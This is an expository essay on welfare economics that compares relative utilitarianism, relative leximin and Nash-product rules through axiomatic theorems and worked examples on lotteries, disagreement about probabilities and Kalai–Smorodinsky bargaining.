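Harsanyi's theorem implies that a society that follows expected utility and respects the Pareto principle must use a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it does not determine the weights. A defender of relative utilitarianism must still show that the weights are equal when everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1.

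Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, treat the weights as something a planner's choices can reveal. Imagine that a planner is indifferent between two lotteries that matter only to Ada and Ben. Ada scores 0.1 higher under one, and Ben scores 0.05 higher under the other. This planner gives Ben's range twice the weight of Ada's. Börgers and Choo then use three axioms to rule out different reasons for such a difference:

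- Separability requires the exchange rate between Ada and Ben to depend only on their own preferences. This prevents the planner from giving Ben extra weight because his preferences are unusual, for instance to protect a minority.
- Invariance concerns options that everyone finds equivalent to some lottery over the others. If people change their minds about which lottery that is, the exchange rates must stay the same. With a rich enough range of possible preferences, this prevents the planner from giving Ben less weight because he has bad taste.
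- Anonymity prevents the planner from favouring Ben because of who he is.

Börgers and Choo show that a planner who follows these axioms must be a relative utilitarian, but they don't argue that a planner ought to follow them. Their separability axiom resembles Sprumont's in making other people's preferences irrelevant, but it concerns the weights in a sum rather than the ranking of two particular outcomes.

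The theorem requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. It also leaves out some combinations of preferences, including any in which two people have the same preferences, because no lottery could then benefit one without benefiting the other. Börgers and Choo left open whether any natural set of axioms works for every combination.

*Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1998) gave an earlier proof that used a stronger condition in place of separability. The condition requires society to reach the same ranking whether it combines everyone's preferences at once or first combines them within subgroups and then combines the results. This proof had a more serious problem. Börgers and Choo found errors in both the theorem and its proof, and they gave a counterexample to one of the results it relies on. The theorem might still be repairable,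 and *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) describes its correctness as an open question.

Dhillon and Mertens's 1999 theorem uses weak monotonicity and continuity axioms in place of the subgroup condition, along with Anonymity, Independence of Redundant Alternatives and the requirement that society follow expected utility. Without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others share that person's preferences.

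The continuity axiom has to be intricate because relative utilitarianism isn't continuous in the ordinary sense. In an example from Börgers and Choo, one person scores three options (1, 0.5 + *e*, 0) and another scores them (0, 0.5 − *e*/2, 1). The totals are 1, 1 + *e*/2 and 1. For any positive *e*, the middle option is strictly best and the other two are tied. If *e* is 0, society is indifferent between all three. This jump matters much less than the one in leximin, since a planner who makes a small mistake about *e* loses only a little total score.

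Karni and Weymark reach equal weights by a much shorter route. They add one axiom, Impartiality, to Harsanyi's. It requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries if only Ada and Ben care about the choice and Ada would gain exactly as much as Ben would lose. If Ada gains 0.2 and Ben loses 0.2, society can be indifferent only if both have the same weight. The same reasoning applies to every pair of people, so all the weights are equal. The argument works for a single set of preferences and needs no assumption about what society would do if people wanted different things.

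However, this proof measures gains on the 0-to-1 scale from the start. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this is a normative judgement and that their arguments for measuring strength of preference this way are contentious. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins in regarding people's equal capacity for satisfaction as an ethical principle, not a scientific finding. Their theorem is therefore useful for someone who already thinks that everyone's range should count the same and wants to know what follows, but it gives a sceptic little reason to agree.

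Marchant's theorem shows that adding up utilities doesn't by itself require the 0-to-1 scale. It characterizes a family of utilitarian rules, and relative utilitarianism is only one of them. In another, each person's range equals the number of levels into which they sort the options, so someone who distinguishes ten levels has five times the range of someone who distinguishes two.

Peitler and Schlag's proof shows more clearly why the weights are equal. It uses one option for each person, which is best for that person and worst for everyone else. With three people, these options score (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). When they are the only options, society must be indifferent between them, because they differ only in whose favourite each one is. The weighted sum for each option is the weight of the person who likes it best, so the weights must be equal.

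Adding these imaginary options to any real problem changes nobody's best or worst, so under Peitler and Schlag's expansion axiom, the ranking of the real options can't change. The equal weights therefore apply to the real problem too. The proof requires at least 2*n* + 4 possible options for *n* people, but they don't all have to be available. Unlike Karni and Weymark's theorem, it covers people with identical preferences, such as persons 1 and 2 in the running example.

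Peitler and Schlag prove a second theorem that takes the endpoints from a different set of options. Their first theorem uses the options currently available, because it requires society to ignore preferences over anything else. The second requires society to rank two options the same way whatever else is available, so the endpoints must come from everything possible in the setting, such as all the prices the monopolist could charge. They recommend the first for bargaining, where nobody would agree to some outcomes, and the second for governments that make a series of separate decisions.

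Sprumont observes that relative utilitarianism, which adds the rescaled utilities, violates only one of the axioms for relative egalitarianism, Preference for Compromise. Relative utilitarianism satisfies Separability, for example, because someone who is indifferent between two outcomes adds the same amount to both totals.

The running example contains a violation of Preference for Compromise:

| | Scores | Sum | Lowest score |
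|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| B or C, with equal probability | (0.3, 0.3, 0.8) | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| A with probability 35%, B with 65% | (0.35, 0.35, 0.65) | 1.35 | 0.35 |

The third lottery is a compromise between the first two rows. Persons 1 and 2 prefer it to the lottery over B and C, and person 3 prefers it to A. Relative leximin ranks it above both because its lowest score, 0.35, is higher than theirs, but the sum ranks it below both. A utilitarian will say that the sum's ranking is correct, because compared with the lottery over B and C, persons 1 and 2 gain only 0.05 each, while person 3 loses 0.15.

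Relative leximin satisfies all the axioms of Peitler and Schlag's first theorem except the requirement that society follow expected utility. So people who accept the other axioms in both theorems have to decide whether society should follow expected utility or favour compromises, even poor ones, and they can't settle this by arguing about the scale.

### Why the product needs only each person's worst option

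The product violates both of those requirements, but it needs less information. We have to know each person's worst option, which sets the zero, but not their best. If we measure person 1's utility in units a tenth the size, every product becomes ten times as large, so the ranking stays the same.

In the running example, C gives raw gains of (6, 60, 1.2) over each person's worst option, with a product of 432. The lottery with a 1/6 probability of A gives about (6.7, 66.7, 1), with a product of about 444. The lottery has the larger product, as it did on the 0-to-1 scale, so we don't have to assume that everyone's range matters equally when we compare products.

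Sprumont (2017), in *Relative Nash welfarism*, proves that this rule follows from three axioms. The first two are Anonymity and a weak Pareto principle, which requires society to share any unanimous strict preference or unanimous indifference. The third, Independence of Harmless Expansions, requires society's ranking of two lotteries to stay the same when it adds options that everyone considers at least as good as their previous worst option. This covers more cases than Independence of Inessential Expansions, because a harmless option may be better than anything previously available.

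As with relative egalitarianism, the proof merges separate problems to show that society must rank lists of utilities consistently. But now only the zero is fixed, so multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number can't change the ranking. With two people, Anonymity makes (3, 1) and (1, 3) equally good. Doubling person 2's utilities in both lists shows that (3, 2) and (1, 6), which both have a product of 6, are equally good too. The same steps work for any two lists with the same product, and the Pareto principle then puts lists with higher products first.

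Surprisingly, axioms that don't mention equality lead to a preference for it. Outcomes with gains of (1, 4) and (4, 1) each have a product of 4, but a coin toss between them gives expected gains of (2.5, 2.5), with a product of 6.25. The preference for the coin toss comes entirely from measuring gains from the worst option without fixing a unit.

Sprumont recommends the product over relative utilitarianism when it is hard to be sure what someone's best option is. For instance, people dividing goods may not yet know how many there will be. They know that the worst outcome is to get nothing, but not how much they could get at best. The product also works for incomes with no upper limit, where range normalization fails.

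The product's weakness is that it equals 0 whenever anyone's rescaled utility is 0. It therefore can't distinguish (1, 1, 0) from (0.1, 0.1, 0), although the first is better for two people and worse for nobody. This violates the stronger Pareto principle that Sprumont uses for relative egalitarianism. In a large population where every option is somebody's worst, the product ranks all the options equally. Lotteries reduce the problem, because the best lottery always gives everyone more than 0. Someone who is indifferent between all the options would also make every product 0, so the calculation has to leave that person out.

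### An option that one person would love

The difference in information matters when the list of options changes. For example, we can add option R, with raw utilities (40, 20, −3), to A, B and C. R is far better for person 1 than any other option, and ties with the worst option for persons 2 and 3. Person 1's range now runs from 0 to 40 instead of 0 to 10, so person 1's scores for A, B and C fall to a quarter of what they were.

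| | Scores with R available | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.25, 1, 0) | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.15, 0.6, 0.6) | 1.35 | 0.054 | 0.15 |
| A with probability 1/6, C with 5/6 | (0.17, 0.67, 0.5) | 1.33 | 0.056 | 0.17 |

The sum used to be higher for A than for C, but is now higher for C. Relative leximin used to rank C above the lottery, but now ranks it below. The product for every old lottery falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the product still ranks them in the same order.

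R has opposite effects under the sum and relative leximin. When person 1's scores shrink, the differences between them shrink too, so person 1's preference for A counts for less in the sum. But the lower scores make person 1 the worst-off person under C, so relative leximin prioritises person 1. Among lotteries over the old options, it now favours one that gives A a probability of about 64%.

Relative leximin therefore gives person 1 a reason to add R. Under the sum, person 3 would be glad to add R, but person 1 would rather keep it off the list unless it has a real chance of winning.

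The product removes this incentive, but adding R to the options can still change what society chooses, because R can be part of the lottery. The product is now highest when C has a probability of about 78% and R has the rest. Relative leximin gives C about 69% and R about 31%, which leaves everyone with a score of about 0.41. The sum is highest when C is certain.

### Measuring from the best option instead

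Multiplying the rescaled utilities does not prevent the addition of an option that is terrible for someone from affecting the result. If society adds option D, which person 3 would hate, the product is 0.8 for A and about 0.33 for C, so A wins, as it does under the other two rules.

Measuring utility from each person's best option instead of their worst can protect against D. Independence of Useless Expansions requires the ranking to stay the same when society adds options that nobody considers better than their old best. Together with Anonymity and the weak Pareto principle, it leads to a mirror image of the Nash product. This rule multiplies people's shortfalls from their best options and prefers outcomes with a smaller product. The proof reverses everyone's preferences and the social ranking, then applies the theorem about harmless expansions.

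The mirror rule needs no information about anyone's worst option, and adding D doesn't change its ranking of A, B and C. But that ranking is hard to defend. A gives persons 1 and 2 their best option and B gives person 3 theirs, so both have a product of shortfalls of 0 and tie for first place. C leaves everyone 0.4 short of their best, so its product is 0.064 and it ranks last.

The mirror rule also penalizes lotteries. If two outcomes involve losses of (1, 4) and (4, 1), a coin toss between them gives expected losses of (2.5, 2.5), which raises the product of the losses from 4 to 6.25. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss below either outcome, whereas the Nash product would rank it above both if the same numbers were gains.

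No rule that depends only on preferences over the acceptable options can satisfy both expansion axioms along with Anonymity and the weak Pareto principle, because the two axioms lead to conflicting rules. Society can ignore additions like R or additions like D, but not both. Peitler and Schlag's second theorem avoids this limit by fixing everyone's endpoints in advance, so adding D or R to the list changes nothing.

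## Lotteries, fair chances and disagreement about probabilities

Relative leximin often selects a genuine lottery, as it did for the friends choosing a restaurant. If we add up scores instead, a lottery is never strictly best, which the economist Peter Diamond saw as a fault in Harsanyi's utilitarianism.

Suppose Ada and Ben both want a prize that only one of them can have. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a reply to Harsanyi's paper of nearly the same name, Diamond (1967) argued that tossing a fair coin for the prize is better than giving it to Ada outright. On the 0-to-1 scale, giving it to Ada scores (1, 0), giving it to Ben scores (0, 1), and the toss gives each an expected score of 0.5. The total is 1 in every case, so relative utilitarianism ranks the three options equally. Relative leximin ranks the toss first because its lowest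 expected score is 0.5 rather than 0.

This case is easier to accept than most arguments for relative leximin, because nobody has to give up a lot so that someone else can gain a little. For the same reason, it doesn't support absolute priority for the lowest score. The Nash product and the sum of the square roots of people's expected scores also rank the toss first.

### The conflict with expected utility

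A society that is indifferent between giving the prize to Ada and giving it to Ben, but prefers the toss, violates the last of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the independence axiom. Under this axiom, mixing the same lottery into both sides of a comparison can't change the ranking. If we mix each option half and half with giving the prize to Ben, giving it to Ada becomes a fair coin toss, and giving it to Ben stays the same. Independence therefore requires society to be indifferent between the toss and giving the prize to Ben.

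Kurata and Nakamura show that the same conflict arises with the sure-thing principle, Leonard Savage's counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities. Under this principle, if two plans have the same result when the coin lands tails, their ranking may depend only on their results for heads.

Suppose society is indifferent between giving the prize to Ada and giving it to Ben, but prefers a coin toss that Ada wins on heads and Ben wins on tails to giving Ben the prize for certain. Because Ben wins on tails under both plans, society's preference must stay the same if we change both so that Ada wins on tails. The toss then becomes giving Ada the prize for certain, and the other plan becomes a reversed toss, which Ben wins on heads. So society must prefer giving Ada the prize to the reversed toss. Ada and Ben are both indifferent between the two tosses, so society must be too.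 Society therefore prefers giving Ada the prize to tossing for it, and prefers tossing for it to giving Ben the prize, which contradicts its indifference between Ada and Ben.

The usual defence of the sure-thing principle is that the coin will land only one way, so what would have happened otherwise shouldn't matter. Someone who agrees with Diamond can reply that it does matter for fairness. When Ada gets the prize, Ben has a stronger complaint if he never had a chance of winning it.

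### Tossing the coin again

Suppose the coin lands and Ada wins. Giving her the prize now scores (1, 0), while another toss would score (0.5, 0.5), so relative leximin recommends tossing again. The same problem recurs after every toss. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, credits versions of this objection to Roger Myerson, John Broome and Peter Hammond.

Giving the lowest score absolute priority makes the problem worse. Suppose each extra toss has a 90% chance of destroying the prize, and Ada and Ben each consider its destruction no worse than losing it to the other. Another toss then gives them expected scores of only (0.05, 0.05), but relative leximin still ranks it above stopping at (1, 0). Three extra tosses would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone gets the prize. At the start, the rule correctly ranks this plan below tossing once and stopping, but once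 someone has won a toss, it ranks tossing again above stopping.

According to Fleurbaey, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal reply that decisions can depend on the past. They argue that society should calculate expected utilities at one relevant time, before the first toss. Ben had his fair chance then, so nobody owes him another.

People treat real lotteries this way, and it seems right. But the instruction to stop has to come from outside the rule, because in Sprumont's framework the social ranking depends only on preferences over the acceptable lotteries, and those may be the same after the toss as before it. Someone therefore has to decide when to apply the rule, and the right time isn't always obvious. If Ada won a fair toss for last year's prize, this year's prize could count as a new decision that calls for a new toss, or as a continuation of the old one, in which case Ben may have a better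 claim.

Broome includes the fairness in people's utilities. Losing a fair toss may be better for Ben than losing because someone picked Ada. Suppose each person scores 0 for losing without a toss, 0.2 for losing a toss and 1 for winning either way. A toss then gives each of them an expected score of 0.6. The total is 1.2, compared with 1 for picking Ada. Even relative utilitarianism therefore recommends a toss, and society can still follow expected utility.

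However, this doesn't stop relative leximin from recommending another toss, because Ben's 0.2 after losing is still below the 0.6 he could expect from tossing again. It also works only if Ada and Ben care about how they win or lose. Range-normalized utilities come from people's own preferences, so they can't include a kind of fairness that matters to society but not to Ada or Ben.

### Equal expectations or equal results

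Even a fair toss leaves one person with the prize and the other with nothing. Some egalitarians think that equality in how things turn out (ex post) matters more than equality in what people could expect beforehand (ex ante). The table shows Ada's and Ben's scores for three options, two of which depend on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed gamble | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
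| Shared gamble | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Safe option | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.45) |

Relative leximin depends only on expected scores, so it ranks the two gambles equally and puts both above the safe option. But only the opposed gamble leads to inequality, and it does so whichever way the coin lands. Relative leximin ranks both of that gamble's possible outcomes below (0.45, 0.45).

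Fleurbaey considers this irrational, and gives a climate example with the same structure. Suppose climate change will either benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than it would have been without climate change. But if everyone's expected utility stays the same, a rule that equalizes expectations treats the change as harmless.

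Fleurbaey argues against such rules by imagining an adviser who shares society's preferences over final outcomes and knows how the coin will land. This adviser would recommend the safe option over the opposed gamble however the coin lands. Society can work that out without knowing the result, so it should follow the advice.

Ada and Ben both prefer the opposed gamble, since each expects 0.5 from it and only 0.45 from the safe option. Any rule that ranks (0.45, 0.45) above both (1, 0) and (0, 1) must therefore either overrule their unanimous preference or choose the gamble even though it ranks both possible outcomes below the safe one. Relative leximin and the Nash product both choose the gamble. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, attribute the conflict to combining fairness with the Pareto principle for risky prospects. Relative utilitarianism avoids this conflict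 only because it ranks (1, 0) above (0.45, 0.45).

Fleurbaey would give up part of the Pareto principle. His method replaces each possible outcome with an equal distribution that society considers just as good, then takes the expected value of those equal levels. For example, if society ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's scores, then (1, 0) is as good as (0.25, 0.25). The opposed gamble is therefore worth 0.25, the safe option 0.45 and the shared gamble 0.5. If society instead ranks outcomes by the lowest score, the opposed gamble is worth 0 and the other two values don't change.

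Maximizing the expected sum of square roots would be worse. It would rank 0.3 each for certain above the shared gamble, although both people prefer the gamble and neither option can create inequality. Fleurbaey's method ranks the gamble higher.

One drawback of Fleurbaey's method is that people who have no stake in a decision can change it. Suppose society uses the lowest score, and a third person, perhaps someone who has already died, scores 0.4 whatever happens. The safe option is then worth 0.4. The shared gamble is worth 0.2, the average of its lowest scores, which are 0.4 on heads and 0 on tails. So the safe option wins, although the gamble would win without the third person. Relative leximin satisfies Separability, so the third person doesn't affect its ranking, and the gamble wins either way.

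The argument from the omniscient adviser also assumes that people's final utilities include everything that matters about an outcome. Fleurbaey acknowledges that if a fair chance is valuable in itself, (1, 0) after a toss can be better than (1, 0) without one. The opposed gamble then isn't certain to turn out worse than the safe option. This is a good reply when a prize is at stake, but it is less convincing in the climate example, because people who lose their homes would get little comfort from learning that people at other latitudes might have lost theirs instead.

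Fleurbaey and Zuber extend this approach to many ways of measuring well-being, including range-normalized utility. They also prove that some attractive conditions on risky choices imply maximin if society's ranking of riskless outcomes doesn't depend on people's attitudes to risk. Range-normalized scores do depend on those attitudes, as the example with 100 coins showed, so this theorem supports maximin on some other scale. In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2019) separate objective from subjective uncertainty and construct two compromises between the ex ante and ex post views.

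### When people disagree about the odds

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In Savage's theory of choice, people can disagree about them. An act specifies the outcome in each possible state of the world, and each person judges acts by their own utilities and probabilities. We can still rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but a person's expected score for an act now depends on their beliefs as well as their tastes.

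Suppose Ada wants a holiday on the coast and Ben wants one in the mountains. They could agree to go to the coast if it rains on Friday and to the mountains if it doesn't. Ada thinks there is a 90% chance of rain, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Each therefore expects a score of 0.9. If a lakeside cabin scores 0.8 for both of them, they both prefer the bet on the weather to the cabin, and relative leximin also ranks the bet higher.

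But they can't both be right about the rain. Whatever its true probability, at least one of them has no more than an even chance of getting their favourite, and would do better with the cabin. The bet looks good to both people only because they disagree about the facts. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

Mongin also proved that disagreement makes preferences much harder to aggregate. Sprumont (2018) summarizes the result in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*. If society's preferences must fit Savage's theory, and society must be indifferent whenever every individual is, then for most combinations of individual preferences society has to copy a single person's preferences. One can avoid this by weakening the Pareto principle, for instance by applying it only when people agree on the relevant probabilities,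 or by keeping the principle and letting society's preferences depart from Savage's theory.

Sprumont takes the second route, arguing that the probabilities in Savage's theory are "just an abstract system of weights" and needn't represent what someone thinks is likely. In an example that Savage discussed with Robert Aumann, a man whose wife is gravely ill might think that she will probably die, but give that possibility a low weight because he wouldn't enjoy anything without her. A weight that isn't a prediction can't be mistaken, so society has less reason to overrule it. Sprumont accepts that people also disagree about how likely things are, and that the Pareto principle is problematic when they do. The bet on Friday's weather seems to be such a case.

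### Rules between adding and maximin

Kurata and Nakamura also keep the Pareto principle. They characterize a family of rules that includes relative utilitarianism and maximin on the 0-to-1 scale, which they call the relative maximin rule. Each rule has a set *M* of possible weights for the people involved, and scores an act *f* by the lowest weighted sum that any of these weights produces:

*W*(*f*) = min over μ in *M* of [μ₁*U*₁(*f*) + μ₂*U*₂(*f*) + … + μₙ*U*ₙ(*f*)]

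Here *U*₁(*f*) is person 1's expected score for the act under person 1's own probabilities. The weights in each list are never negative and add up to 1. If *M* contains only one list of weights, the rule is a form of relative utilitarianism. If *M* contains every possible list, the lowest sum comes from putting all the weight on the person with the lowest score, so the rule is relative maximin.

In an intermediate case with two people, each person's weight can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The weighted sum is lowest when the person with the lower score has a weight of 0.7, so (0.4, 1) is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58.

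| Expected scores | Equal weights only | Weights from 0.3 to 0.7 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 1) | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.4 |
| (0.41, 0.41) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The intermediate rule ranks the coin toss as Diamond does. Unlike relative utilitarianism, it also ranks (0.6, 0.6) above (0.4, 1). But unlike relative maximin, it doesn't require the better-off person to give up 0.59 so that the other can gain 0.01. A gain to the worse-off person outweighs a loss to the better-off person as long as the loss is less than 7/3 times as large. Since nobody's weight is ever 0, the rule always ranks an outcome higher if one person gains and nobody loses, so it doesn't need leximin's tie-breaks.

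Gaining these advantages means giving up Separability. With three people, suppose the lowest score gets a weight of 0.6 and the others get 0.2 each. If person 3 scores 1 regardless, (0.4, 0.8, 1) has a value of 0.60 and (0.5, 0.6, 1) has a value of 0.62. If person 3 scores 0.3 regardless, the values become 0.42 and 0.40, so the ranking reverses even though the choice doesn't affect person 3.

### Mixing outcomes and mixing acts

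Kurata and Nakamura derive this family from six axioms. Three are familiar: a weak version of the Pareto principle, continuity, and Independence of Inessential Expansions. Under the fourth, belief irrelevance, people's beliefs must not affect how society ranks outcomes that are certain. The other two are new.

Weak preference for mixing applies when an event that everyone considers 50% likely decides between two outcomes. Society must then rank the resulting act at least as high as one of the two outcomes. The condition excludes rules that favour whoever is already better off, but relative utilitarianism satisfies it.

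Restricted certainty independence applies only when people have the same utilities for all outcomes and differ only in their beliefs. It requires that society's ranking of two acts stay the same when we mix the same certain outcome, in the same proportion, into both. Suppose two acts score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.41, 0.41). Mixing each half and half with an outcome that everyone likes best gives (0.9, 0.6) and (0.705, 0.705). The intermediate rule ranks the second act higher before and after the mixing. The Nash product violates the axiom because it ranks the second act higher before the mixing and the first act higher afterwards.

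The restriction to shared tastes is important. Suppose two acts score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and we mix each half and half with an outcome that scores (0, 1). The mixtures score (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9). An egalitarian could reasonably rank the original acts equally but prefer the first mixture, because the added outcome makes the first act more equal and the second less equal. Without the restriction, the axiom forbids this, and Kurata and Nakamura prove that only relative utilitarianism remains. Their proof doesn't need weak preference for mixing.

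Mixing acts is difficult when people disagree about probabilities, since an event with a 50% chance according to Ada may have a 90% chance according to Ben. Kurata and Nakamura use Lyapunov's convexity theorem to split each event on which an act depends into two parts, so that everyone agrees on what fraction of the event's probability each part has, even if they disagree about how likely the event is. Replacing the act's outcome on one part of every event then has the same effect, in everyone's view, as mixing by an objective lottery.

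### A simpler route to relative leximin

Sprumont's proof for lotteries relied on Preference for Compromise, which compares three lotteries and sets conditions on how everyone ranks them. Kurata and Nakamura replace it with strong preference for mixing, which involves only two outcomes and an event. If the event decides which outcome occurs, society must rank the resulting act at least as high as one of the outcomes, however likely people think the event is. They prove that relative leximin is the only rule that satisfies this axiom along with Anonymity, Separability, belief irrelevance, Independence of Inessential Expansions and the stronger Pareto principle. If we drop Anonymity and Separability, add continuity and use the weaker Pareto principle, we get relative maximin.

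Strong preference for mixing is easier to state than Preference for Compromise, but it requires society to accept equally poor compromises. Suppose Ada now thinks there is a 1% chance of rain and Ben thinks there is a 99% chance. The plan to go to the coast if it rains and to the mountains otherwise then scores 0.01 for each of them, because each is almost sure that it will lead to the other's preferred holiday. Strong preference for mixing requires society to rank this plan at least as high as either of the tied holidays, just as Preference for Compromise did with the motel. Someone who likes fair coin tosses but not this result can accept only weak preference for mixing.

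### Weights that depend on beliefs

Sprumont's results on uncertainty lead to the other two ways of combining scores. The 2018 paper characterizes rules that multiply people's expected utilities, each measured from that person's worst outcome and raised to an exponent. The exponent works as a weight and can depend on everyone's beliefs but not on their utilities. The axioms are the weak Pareto principle, continuity and Independence of Harmless Expansions.

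Sprumont gives a medical example of why the product is useful when people's best outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two patients have different diseases, and the treatment for each disease could be absent, good or excellent, scoring 0, 0.5 or 1 for that patient. A good treatment for the first disease alone scores (0.5, 0), and one for the second alone scores (0, 0.5), so relative utilitarianism and relative leximin both rank them equally. But if an excellent treatment for the second disease turns out to be impossible, a good one becomes the second patient's best outcome and scores 1, and both rules then favour the second patient. Under these rules, society would need to know whether an excellent treatment was possible even to choose between two good ones. The product ranks the two good treatments equally in either case.

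*Relative utilitarianism under uncertainty* (Sprumont 2019) characterizes rules that add up people's expected scores, again with weights that can depend on everyone's beliefs. The key axiom is the sure-thing principle, which rules out Diamond's preference for the coin toss. Kurata and Nakamura's belief irrelevance makes the weights independent of beliefs. This simplifies their rules but prevents society from giving less weight to someone whose beliefs are absurd.

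Disagreement about probabilities matters most for egalitarian rules. Suppose 100 people with the same tastes are deciding where to have lunch. Everyone scores 1 for eating outdoors in the sun, 0.5 for eating indoors and 0 for eating outdoors in the rain. Ninety-nine of them think there is a 95% chance of sun, and one thinks there is a 10% chance. Relative leximin selects eating indoors, because the pessimist's expected score for eating outdoors is only 0.1, even though nobody's interests conflict. The rule gives priority to whoever has the lowest expected score, whether that person dislikes the likely outcomes or just thinks bad outcomes are likely.

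Another of Kurata and Nakamura's theorems uses an axiom that grants this kind of veto to characterize relative maximin. Under this axiom, if people have the same tastes and even one of them strictly prefers a certain outcome to an uncertain act, society must strictly prefer it too. Relative maximin is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with the weak Pareto principle, continuity and Independence of Inessential Expansions.

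A more sensible approach to the lunch is to combine people's beliefs before combining their preferences, as Fleurbaey and Zuber tentatively suggest. *Belief-averaging and relative utilitarianism* (Brandl 2021) characterizes a rule that does this by averaging everyone's probabilities and then adding up their range-normalized utilities. The average chance of sun is about 94%, so everyone eats outdoors. In the holiday example, the average chance of rain is 50%, so the cabin has a higher total (1.6) than the bet on the weather (1).

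One could also average the beliefs and then apply leximin. The bet would score (0.5, 0.5) and the cabin (0.8, 0.8), so leximin would again choose the cabin. But Ada and Ben both prefer the bet, so this violates the Pareto principle, which the theorems of Sprumont and of Kurata and Nakamura all assume. Averaging can also give too much weight to uninformed beliefs, for instance if the pessimist at lunch is the only one who has seen the forecast.

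## Comparison with the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution

Relative egalitarianism descends from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to a narrower problem, two-person bargaining. The two people can have any outcome from some set if they agree on it, and each gets a fallback if they don't. The utilities of the two fallbacks make up the status quo point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both people the same fraction of the most they could each gain over the status quo. It often selects the same outcome as relative leximin, but the solutions can differ if one person has a better fallback or if more than two people are bargaining.

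### The solution for two people

There are three steps:

1. Find the highest utility each person could get from any outcome that leaves nobody below the status quo.
2. Combine these two utilities into a single point, the ideal point. It is usually out of reach, because one person's best outcome is rarely also the other's.
3. Move in a straight line from the status quo towards the ideal point, and stop at the last feasible point.

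Suppose Ada and Ben both have a fallback of 0 and can choose any lottery over options worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). The ideal point is (1, 1), and the line from the fallback point to the ideal point leaves the feasible set at (0.75, 0.75).

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept three of the axioms that Nash used in 1950. The outcome must be Pareto optimal, treat both people equally if the problem looks the same from both sides, and not depend on the zero or unit of anyone's utility. They dropped Nash's fourth axiom, which required the choice to stay the same when rejected outcomes become unavailable.

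Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, recounts Luce and Raiffa's objection to this fourth axiom. If Ada and Ben can choose only lotteries over (1, 0) and (0, 1), the obvious agreement is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose that every outcome worth more than 0.5 to Ben is then removed. Nash's axiom keeps the agreement at (0.5, 0.5), which now gives Ben the most he can get but Ada only half of the most she can get. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.67, 0.33), which gives each person two thirds of the most they can get.

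The axiom that replaced Nash's is now usually called restricted monotonicity. It requires that nobody end up with less when the feasible set expands without changing anyone's highest or lowest utility. Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of people's gains, violates it. Suppose an option worth 1 to Ada and 0.7 to Ben joins the three in the first example. Nash's solution chooses the new option because it has the highest product, so Ben drops from 0.75 to 0.7, even though he could now have at least as much as before for any given utility for Ada. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead chooses the new option with probability 77% and Ben's favourite with probability 23%, which raises both people to about 0.77.

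The four axioms leave only one solution. To see why, rescale both people's utilities so that the status quo is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), and let (*k*, *k*) be the last feasible point on the line from the status quo to the ideal point. Assume that people can always give up utility, and ignore outcomes below the status quo. A smaller problem containing only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (*k*, *k*) and lotteries over them is symmetric, so its solution must be (*k*, *k*). Restoring the other outcomes changes neither person's highest or lowest utility, so each must still get at least *k*. No feasible outcome gives one person more than *k* and the other at least *k*, so the solution remains (*k*, *k*).

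### When relative leximin agrees

If the status quo is the worst outcome for both people, each person's range-normalized utility equals the fraction they receive of their greatest possible gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then selects the highest point at which the two normalized utilities are equal.

Relative leximin selects the same point if lotteries are available. If a lottery gave Ada a lower score than Ben, shifting a little probability to Ada's favourite option would raise the lower score. The best lottery therefore gives both people the same score.

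Without lotteries, this argument fails. If the only options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8), relative leximin picks the third, but the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through none of them. With lotteries, both rules pick a mix of the first and third options that gives each person about 0.57.

### Should a better fallback count?

Suppose Ada and Ben are choosing between two joint businesses. Ada's preferred business is worth 10 to her and 0 to Ben, or (10, 0), and Ben's is worth (0, 10). If they can't agree, Ada keeps a job she values at 4 and Ben has nothing, so the status quo is (4, 0).

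Both people's utilities range from 0 to 10, so relative leximin selects a fair coin toss, which gives (5, 5). Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, only outcomes worth at least 4 to Ada, her status quo utility, count. Ada's utility can then rise from 4 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 6, so each can gain at most 6. Each person gets half of that gain, which gives (7, 3), or a 70% chance of Ada's business.

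The restriction to outcomes that leave nobody below the status quo affects the answer. If Ben's best outcome could be one that Ada would refuse, the ideal point would be (10, 10) and the line would stop at (6.25, 3.75). *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution* (Chen, 2000) shows that a similar choice matters for the axioms, because individual monotonicity is much stronger when it covers the whole feasible set.

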